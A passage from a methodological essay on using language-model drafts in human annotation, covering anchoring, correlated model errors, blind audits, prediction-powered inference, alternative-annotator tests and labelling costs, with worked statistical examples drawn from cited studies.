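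By then, showing raters the full output with its confidence had become harmful overall. They got 70.0 per cent of the 280 right, four percentage points less than raters who saw none of it.

Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. But they compared waves, not the same individuals over time, so better raters may also have been more likely to come back. Either way, a display that helped new annotators in a pilot may be useless or harmful a few months later. A project can check by hiding the model's output on a random share of items throughout the work and comparing accuracy with and without it.

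### What would count as evidence for a reasoning step?

A fact-checking program can quote a web page and leave the conclusion to the reader, but a reasoning step often has no outside source to quote. For a calculation, the nearest equivalent is to recompute the quantities and show where each one came from. Beside step 3 of the shop solution, a checker might see that 25 per cent of 80 is 20 and 25 per cent of 100 is 25, with links to the lines where 80 and 100 first appear. The display puts the two results side by side and leaves the checker to judge the step.

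Other labels need different material. To decide what a step does, a checker could use the codebook's definitions and the model's provisional answer before and after the step, which would make it easy to recognise a "double-check" that changes nothing. For a medical trace, the display could quote the patient's record. Omissions are harder to spot, but a checker could look for them using a list of the conditions that a conclusion requires, like the one reviewers had in *RGDT-Bench*. For a label such as "convincing", there may be nothing to show except the text, and highlighting some of its words would favour one reading.

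Even neutral material can reveal the model's verdict by where it appears. If the recalculated numbers appear only beside step 3, checkers will guess that the model flagged it. To avoid this, the numbers would have to appear beside all the steps, or beside steps chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the draft label.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2025) tested displays that come close to this. They randomly assigned 125 people to one of four ways of viewing solutions to school maths problems. Each person judged ten solutions and had to find the faulty step in any that seemed wrong. One group read ordinary text. The other three groups used interactive layouts with a summary of the quantities in the problem and a colour for each variable. None of the layouts included a verdict.

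| Layout | Error detection rate | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Steps as lines of simple code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram linking each value to the next | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The layout that showed most directly what each value depended on worked best, and it was also the fastest. This is encouraging, because raters in the fact-checking study had to spend extra time to benefit from evidence. But the layouts differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which feature helped. Nine in ten of the solutions in the team's pool contained a planted error, so the results also provide little evidence about how often people would wrongly reject sound steps. And the problems had only four to seven steps each. In a trace of several hundred steps, a diagram could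 become as hard to read as the text.

### Judging before seeing the draft

Another way to limit anchoring is to show people the draft only after they have given their own label. In *WhoSaidIt*, from the language-learning company Duolingo, annotators first labeled short sentences without seeing any model output. The labels recorded what each sentence reveals about the speaker, such as age or diet. A senior expert then audited some labels at random and reviewed selected cases in which the model and the annotator disagreed. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence for changing it.

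The draft is still useful at this late stage because it can include labels that a person missed. Measured against the final labels, the older annotations that the project set out to repair were rarely wrong when they assigned an attribute, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes. But they often missed about half of the cases where an attribute applied. The share of missed cases in the whole collection is probably lower, because the team deliberately selected many sentences where a model disagreed with the old labels.

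If researchers keep the labels a person gives before and after seeing the model's drafts, they can measure how often the drafts improve labels and how often they make them worse. Suppose a person and a model each label 100 steps as right or wrong and disagree on 20. After seeing the drafts, the person switches to the model's label on 12 of them. If an expert who sees neither label agrees with 9 of those switches, the drafts corrected 9 labels and made 3 wrong. Because the person gave the first labels without seeing the drafts, researchers can also use them to measure agreement with the model without the inflation described earlier.

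This order improves the labels but saves no labour, because the person labels from scratch and then looks at the draft as well. *WhoSaidIt* doesn't compare it with showing the draft first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make an initial decision. But people can still follow the model too readily in their second judgment, which is another reason to keep the first.

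A variant shows annotators the model's reasoning but not its label. In *ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026), annotators labelled 500 utterances from conversations, then read a model's reasoning about each one and could revise their labels. Kappa between annotators rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for whether an utterance expressed an opinion. Yet the annotators changed only 0.74 per cent of their sentiment labels and 1.05 per cent of their opinion labels.

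Those figures are hard to reconcile. Two people who label 500 utterances produce 1,000 labels, so changing 0.74 per cent of them would settle at most about 7 disagreements, or 1.5 per cent of the utterances. That could raise kappa by 0.22 only if chance agreement were at least about 93 per cent, which would mean that nearly all the utterances had the same sentiment. Either the data were that lopsided and a few utterances produced the whole rise, or one of the published figures is wrong.

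The study doesn't measure accuracy either, so the annotators may have agreed more because the same text had influenced them all, as Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge. No group reconsidered its labels without reading the reasoning, so a second look alone might have had an effect. An explanation that dwells on a speaker's complaints also strongly implies a negative sentiment. In the fact-checking study, raters who saw the reasoning without any judgments did slightly worse than unassisted raters when the model was wrong, though that difference could be due to chance.

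### Two drafts that conflict

A checker can accept a single draft without thinking, but at least has to choose when shown two different ones. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used this idea to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, which list doctors' names, addresses and consultation hours. Two models from different companies transcribed each page. If their versions of a field, such as an address, matched, the program accepted it. If not, a person saw the page beside both versions, with the differing characters highlighted.

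A second pair of models and a second person did the same work separately. A final reviewer then settled the fields where the two finished versions differed. This was tested on one page with about 380 fields, for which two annotators had prepared a gold set without model help. The four models got between 4.4 and 14.1 per cent of words wrong. After human correction, the error rate was 3.0 per cent in one version and 0.8 per cent in the other. After the final review, it was 0.3 per cent.

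This is a very low error rate for the amount of human work. The first two people changed 18 and 26 per cent of the fields, and the reviewer changed 4 per cent. But much of this accuracy may come from the duplication. For example, one annotator accidentally left a whole entry blank, and comparing the two versions revealed the mistake. Yi argues that two conflicting drafts also reduce anchoring, but the study had no comparison group that corrected only one draft.

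One of the two remaining errors occurred where both drafts were wrong. The page has the name "Taibout", split by a hyphen at the end of a line. In the second pair of models, one read "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", and the person chose "Taitbout". When two drafts conflict, at least one is wrong, but a checker who sees the difference highlighted may naturally assume that the other is right. For the shop problem, one model might mark step 4 as the first error and another might mark step 5. A checker who only chose between them would miss the actual first error, in step 3. The form should therefore include "neither" and require the checker to look at the original before choosing.

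The fact-checking study tested the same idea in a limited way by showing one group of raters two opposing arguments. These raters showed no over-reliance, but they were right on 64.9 per cent of the 280 sentences, compared with 67.3 per cent for people who saw nothing. The difference isn't significant. Jain and colleagues note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and that the two arguments gave raters a lot to read. Conflicting drafts may work better for transcription because a reader can compare two spellings with the page in seconds, whereas comparing two long arguments about a proof would take much more effort.

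### Confident errors

Confidence based on repeated runs measures how consistently a model gives the same answer. If a model has wrongly learned that a 25 per cent rise and a 25 per cent cut cancel out, it may mark step 3 correct in all 50 runs. The label then has a confidence of 1, so no person checks it.

How often this happens depends on the task. In the fact-checking study, about 8 per cent of the labels that skipped human review were wrong. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a much worse result on a task about empathy. A model gave 78 per cent of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3 per cent of those labels matched the gold set, barely more than the 37.1 per cent for the whole task. Sending people only the labels below that threshold would have given them about a fifth of the items to check and kept many labels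 that disagreed with the gold set.

Some of that disagreement may be human label variation. If so, confidence is still a poor guide, because it doesn't show which items people would disagree about. On most of the study's other tasks, confidence did help rank labels by reliability. A project can therefore use confidence to decide which labels to check first, but it needs a sample of human labels for its own task before deciding which to leave unchecked.

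### Errors that models share

Sending people only the labels on which two models disagree, as Zhao and colleagues did for audio traces, misses any case where both models make the same error. Yi multiplies two models' error rates, 8.7 and 4.4 per cent, to estimate that both would be wrong on about 0.4 per cent of fields. The program would accept even fewer wrong answers, because the two models would usually make different mistakes and so disagree.

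That calculation assumes that the models err independently, but both models in the first pair misread the name "Taibout" as "Taitbout", so the program accepted the error without a person checking it. Yi blames the unclear printing, which can mislead any reader in the same way. Taitbout is also the name of a street in Paris, so the models may have reproduced a spelling from their training data. The second person had chosen the same spelling, so the two finished versions matched and the final reviewer never saw the field.

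Larger studies suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, including ones with different designs. Better models will therefore disagree less often, leaving people fewer labels to check, but more of the remaining mistakes may go unnoticed because the models agree on them.

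Using more models doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. A person shown every model's answer would therefore have seen the right one almost every time, but would still have had to recognise it.

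If people check only the labels on which two models disagree, they miss the errors the models share. Step labels are especially prone to this because they often have only two values, so two models that mislabel the same step always agree, whereas two models that misread a name can spell it differently. Suppose each model mislabels 10 per cent of steps. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of steps and they disagree on 18 per cent, so people see nine in ten of each model's errors. If instead each model is wrong half of the time when the other is, both are wrong on 5 per cent of steps and they disagree on only 10 per cent. People then have less to check, but half of each model's errors enter the dataset unchecked. Asking the models for the type of error or the reason for a verdict would expose some of these cases, since two models can agree that a step is wrong for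 incompatible reasons. It wouldn't help where both overlook an error.

These labels can also distort later comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for scoring others and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key. A wrong label that two models agreed on would have the same effect in a benchmark, because any tested model that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

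### Auditing what nobody checked

The only way to find out how many errors have passed is to have people label a random sample of the accepted items. Yi did this when applying the method to 13,595 fields, checking one accepted field in each of 60 columns, and found no errors. But if 4.9 per cent of the accepted fields were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in 20, so several hundred fields could be wrong. Showing with the same certainty that the error rate is below 0.4 per cent, the rate expected under independence, would take a random sample of about 750 accepted fields with no errors.

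Yi had also dropped 150 of the original 210 columns before any human correction, partly because the models agreed too little on them. The audit therefore covers only the pages that were easiest for the models.

The opposite kind of selection affects datasets that consist mainly of disputed items. *WhoSaidIt* sampled about two sentences where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the old labels for every one where it agreed. No model achieved an F1 above 0.44 at recognising a child speaker on the relabelled sentences, but scores rose above 0.7 on a larger set that included the sentences left out of the sample. Neither figure shows how models perform on ordinary sentences, because even the larger set was roughly balanced between sentences with and without each attribute. To estimate accuracy on the whole collection, researchers would have to weight each sentence according to how likely it was to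 be sampled.

Whichever items an audit covers, the auditors should label them blind.

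## When is fully human annotation worth its cost?

A blind human label can expose a model's mistake only if the label is correct. Human annotators make mistakes too, and researchers now use models to find them.

### Errors in human labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, searched for wrong labels in 14 fact-checking datasets. Each item consists of a document and a statement, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. The team started with 1,749 items and narrowed them down in three steps:

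1. Four models judged every item and explained their verdicts. The team kept the items on which at least one model contradicted the existing label, about 40 per cent of the total.
2. GPT-4o mini then checked whether the models' explanations were complete, coherent and sound. Only 344 items passed all three checks.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these items together with a model's explanation. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.

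They concluded that the existing label was wrong for 117 items (6.7 per cent of the original labels), that the model was wrong about 68, and that the other 159 were ambiguous. After the team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

Anchoring could have affected these decisions. The annotators always read an argument against the existing label and none for it, and no other group judged the items without the model's explanation. Both annotators also read the same explanation, so their verdicts weren't fully independent. They didn't accept every explanation: they rejected 68, and they agreed with each other on only 52.4 per cent of items in the first round. But if pairs of annotators accepted a third of the false explanations, as individuals did with wrong drafts in the emissions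 experiment, the 68 rejected explanations would be two thirds of 102 false ones, and 34 of the 117 "corrections" would have replaced a right label with a wrong one. That would still leave 83 real errors, or 4.7 per cent of the labels. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the datasets contain human errors, but some of the individual corrections may be wrong.

The new ranking is less secure, because annotators checked an item only if a model disagreed with its label. Nobody looked for human errors that the models also made. The selection also helps explain why OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 on the ambiguous items, far worse than guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. But these items were in the set because a model had contradicted their labels, and o1 probably contradicted them for similar reasons. Removing them was bound to help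 o1 and similar models. The team left the four models that had selected the items out of the ranking, which removes only the most direct advantage.

Errors are harder to identify in labels for emotions or moral views, where several answers may be reasonable. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a label as reasonable if someone who would choose a different one can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. Its method puts a text and its existing label among the examples in a prompt, then has the model label the same text again. Since the model could simply copy the existing label, a different answer means that label is probably far from any the model would rate as plausible. The method then flags the label and proposes the model's answer instead. An unusual but plausible label should not be flagged, because including it in the prompt makes the model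 more likely to repeat it.

Six of the team's colleagues judged emotion labels for a set of tweets that a small version of GPT-4o had also labelled. They found the existing label reasonable in 42 of the 60 cases where the model had copied it, but in only 12 of the 39 where it hadn't. For those 39 tweets, they also compared the existing label with the model's replacement, shown in random order, and preferred the replacement 31 times. This is a fairer comparison than reading a model's argument for one side. However, the judges were all male student researchers in their twenties, a narrow group for deciding which emotions are reasonable. In a dataset about reclaimed slurs, the method was also worse at reproducing labels that assumed an LGBTQ speaker, so it may treat some minority readings as errors.

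The corrected labels hardly improved training. A classifier trained and tested on them had an F1 of 0.692, compared with 0.689 for the original labels. When the team corrected only the training labels, the score fell to 0.680. Training on labels that the model had produced without seeing the existing ones gave 0.613. People also had no clear preference for GPT-4's own labels over the dataset's, choosing them in 28 of 60 comparisons. A model can therefore help find human errors without being a better annotator than people. Chochlakis and colleagues suggest showing a flagged text to its annotator again instead of always adopting the model's label.

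### Correcting a total with a random sample

If a study only needs to know how common something is, people need to label only a random sample, without seeing the model's labels. Researchers can then use the differences between the human and model labels to correct the model's total. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops the same idea for machine-learning predictions and for quantities such as regression coefficients. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming that the model is accurate.

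For a simple average, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, write the estimate as a sum of two parts:

estimate = average model label over all items + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

Suppose a model labels 10,000 reasoning steps and calls 1,200 of them, or 12 per cent, wrong. People then label a random 500 steps without seeing the model's labels:

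| | People: "right" | People: "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: "right" | 412 | 28 | 440 |
| Model: "wrong" | 13 | 47 | 60 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

If "wrong" counts as 1 and "right" as 0, the human label minus the model label is +1 for 28 steps, −1 for 13 and 0 for the rest. These differences average 15 / 500, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 3 = 15 per cent.

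The standard error depends mainly on how much the differences vary. Their variance is 41 / 500 − 0.03², or 0.0811, and dividing by 500 gives 0.000162. The model's average over 10,000 steps adds 0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000, or 0.000011. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 1.3 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 15 per cent, but with a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 500), or 1.6 points.

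People would have to label about 750 steps to get a standard error of 1.3 points from human labels alone. Adding the model's 10,000 labels to the 500 human ones is therefore worth about 250 more human labels. The gain is modest even though the model agrees with people on 92 per cent of steps, with a kappa of 0.65. If they disagreed on only 21 of the 500 steps instead of 41, the human and model labels together would be worth about 1,400 human labels.

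A bad model can make the estimate less precise. If the model marked 12 per cent of steps at random, the standard error would rise to about 2.1 points. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7 and gives a standard error of 1.2 points. For a useless model, the weight would be close to 0, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

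Using the model's labels without correction would give an estimate of 12 per cent with a standard error of 0.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 11.4 to 12.6 and exclude the corrected estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns of the same mistake when researchers plan a study, because treating predictions as true labels makes a small sample look large enough. To reach a standard error of 1 point in the example, people need to label about 850 steps with the model's help or 1,275 without it.

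The corrected figure estimates what people would have marked if they had labelled all 10,000 steps. If people usually overlook missing steps, the estimate will be too low as well.

### Why the sample has to be blind

Suppose the people labelling the 500 steps can see the model's labels and have a deference rate of 0.5, close to the rate that would explain the community conversations results. About half of the 41 differences would disappear, and the correction would shrink from 3 points to 1.5. The estimate would fall to 13.5 per cent and be less accurate. It would also look more precise, because the model and the people would seem to agree more, which would lower the standard error to just under 1 point.

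In general, a deference rate of *r* multiplies the correction by 1 − *r*, so if checkers accepted every draft, the correction would be zero. Reviewing more labels can't fix this. With 2,000 reviewed labels, the confidence interval in the example would run from about 12.4 to 14.6 per cent and exclude the right answer.

Song and colleagues note that the correction will be too small if the model's errors look smaller in the labelled sample than they are elsewhere. This can happen when researchers adjust a prompt until the model matches the 500 human labels, then use the same labels for the correction. They should either use separate labels for the two purposes or divide the labels into groups and correct each group with a version of the model or prompt developed on the others.

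The sample also has to represent the whole dataset. If people label more of the doubtful steps, every step still needs a known chance of selection, and the calculation has to use weights to correct for the unequal chances, as with the disputed sentences in *WhoSaidIt*.

### Wrong conclusions from accurate labels

Most studies of reasoning compare groups, such as correct and incorrect traces. Even highly accurate labels can create a false difference between groups if the error rate is higher in one group than in the other. Suppose two models each spend 10 per cent of their steps on verification. A third model labels 5,000 steps from each and correctly labels all the verification steps, but also mislabels as verification another 2 per cent of the first model's steps and 7 per cent of the second's. More than 95 per cent of its labels are correct, but they show a difference of 5 percentage points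 between the models, about seven standard errors from zero, when there is none.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, using both human labels and labels from 18 models with several prompts each. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

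Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a false difference for 26 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed it 4 per cent of the time. The overall measure gives both groups of hypotheses equal weight, which puts the risk of a wrong conclusion at 31 per cent for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the smallest models. All of these models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the weak link between accuracy and sound conclusions is more likely to last. In one task, some labels reached an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. High agreement between human annotators didn't predict a lower risk either.

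Some of these wrong conclusions are weak evidence of poor labels. When a result based on human labels has a p-value of 0.049, changing a handful of labels can make it non-significant. Wrong conclusions were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they were still common far from it, where small random changes wouldn't explain them.

The researchers also found it easy to get a desired result by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. Each task had at least 90 combinations, so some would have produced one by chance. That is a good reason to choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and to report every combination tried.

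Baumann and colleagues then tested ways to reduce the risk using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels lowered the risk to about 20 per cent, better on average than any method that included model labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the rate of false differences at 30 to 38 per cent. Statistical corrections related to the one above brought that rate down to around the intended 5 per cent, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more real differences than the uncorrected mixtures. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could reduce the overall risk.

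This is hard to reconcile with the theory that, in large samples, a well-tuned correction is at least as precise as human labels alone. The guarantee is weaker for small samples, and comparing two groups splits the sample. If a category makes up 5 per cent of texts, 1,000 labels contain only about 50 examples, perhaps 25 in each group. Estimating the model's errors separately for each group from so few examples adds noise. Also, not every correction the team tested adjusts how much weight the model's labels receive.

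The test also favoured human labels. The team removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as free of error. It then drew the 1,000 labels from the same set it used to determine the right conclusion, and in at least four tasks they made up more than half of that set. Labels from a new group of annotators would have matched the set less closely. Still, the corrected methods used labels from the same source, so this doesn't explain why human labels alone did better than those methods. It is useful to calculate the result from the human sample alone as well. If the corrected result has a wider confidence interval, the model's labels aren't helping.

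### Can a model replace an annotator?

A project may need a label for every item, not only a total. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can do an annotator's job when no gold set exists. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label the same random items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researchers leave out one person. For each item, they calculate what share of the other people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person left out.
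3. They count the items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and the items on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A t-test shows whether the model's share of items is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the higher cost of human labels. The paper sets it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
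5. The researchers repeat this for every person and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model and one annotator tie on 80 of 100 steps, the annotator does better on 12 and the model does better on 8. The annotator's share is 0.92 and the model's is 0.88. The model still wins easily if the annotator is an expert (p < 0.001), but the same labels don't give a significant result if the annotator is a crowdworker (p = 0.09), because the test gives the model a larger allowance against experts. The larger allowance makes sense as a judgment about money, but it sets the lowest standard for work that people usually give to experts because mistakes are serious.

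On nine of the ten datasets tested, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. A task's overall result could hide large differences within it. For images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape. A project that labels both whether a step is wrong and what type of error it contains should therefore run the test separately for each label.

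Rare errors are a more serious problem. Suppose a tenth of steps are wrong, and each of three people independently catches 70 per cent of the wrong steps and mistakenly flags 3 per cent of the right ones. Suppose also that we replace the model with a program that labels every step "right". The person left out will do better than the program on about 3.4 per cent of steps, and the program will do better on about 3.2 per cent, because it never flags a right step. With 100 steps, the program would usually pass the test without finding a single error, even with the strict allowance for crowdworkers. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced labels, and anyone labelling reasoning steps should use it.

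A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), handles this case better because it corrects for chance agreement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if it is clear that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10 per cent. The program that finds no errors would lower alpha from 0.46 to about 0.21 and fail. The test also works when different people label different items, as is common in large projects.

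Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35.3 per cent), or in 95 (47.3 per cent) if each used its best prompt. High agreement among people did not guarantee that a model would pass. In a dataset about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of their labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best. One image dataset had a separate set of correct labels, which could be used to check the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

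Both tests require blind labels, because a model would pass too easily against reviewed ones. Omar and colleagues also recommend using their test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because random labels can pass when people barely agree with one another. Baumann and colleagues checked their results against the older test and found that passing doesn't make a model safe for comparing groups. A model can be as accurate as a typical person and still make more mistakes in one group than in the other.

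### Comparing the costs

The cost of human labels depends mostly on how long each item takes to label. The table shows the hours one person would need, calculated from times measured in studies, most of them described in earlier sections.

| Task | Time per item | 500 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the faulty step in a short school maths solution | 65 seconds | 9 hours | 180 hours |
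| Checking a statement against a document, with a model's explanation | 4 minutes | 33 hours | 667 hours |
| Checking an explanation of a software bug | 6 minutes | 50 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Labelling the frames in a sentence from scratch | 15 minutes | 125 hours | 2,500 hours |

If a project only needs a total, labelling a blind sample of 500 of the 10,000 items saves 95 per cent of the work. Model drafts cut labelling time by only 13 per cent for frames and about a third for emotions in Polish texts, and they saved no time on the community conversations. Having people review all 10,000 drafts would therefore usually cost much more than labelling a blind sample and give a less trustworthy total.

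A benchmark needs a reliable label for every item, but it can be much smaller than a training set. At the measured speed, three blind human labels for each of 1,000 school maths solutions would take about 54 hours. That is little time for labels that many later studies will treat as correct. The same work would take 5,400 hours for a training set of 100,000 solutions, and researchers can test the trained model on problems with known answers. Model labels make more sense for training sets, with a sample labelled blind by people to measure the model's errors.

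The case for fully human annotation is stronger for subjective labels. A single model label can't show how readers differ, and five blind readings of 200 community quotes took only about 15 hours of annotators' time.

Rare categories cost more to measure than these figures suggest. Suppose about 1 per cent of 10,000 steps explain why an attempt failed. A random sample of 500 would contain only about five. Researchers could instead have people label all 200 steps that a model puts in this category, along with a random 500 of the other 9,800. If people confirm 70 of the 200 and find 2 more among the 500, the estimated total is 70 + 2 × 9,800 / 500, or about 109. The standard error is about 28, compared with 39 for a simple random sample of 700 steps. All of the remaining uncertainty comes from steps that the model may have missed, and only more human labels can reduce it.

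The only prices for explanations come from the study of persuasive images. At those prices, judging 10,000 rationales would cost 6,000 dollars with three people per rationale and 170 dollars with a model. Using the model for all 10,000 and having three people judge each rationale in a blind sample of 500 would cost 470 dollars, which is hard to improve on for estimating how many rationales are sound. To learn why annotators chose their labels, researchers still need explanations the annotators wrote themselves.
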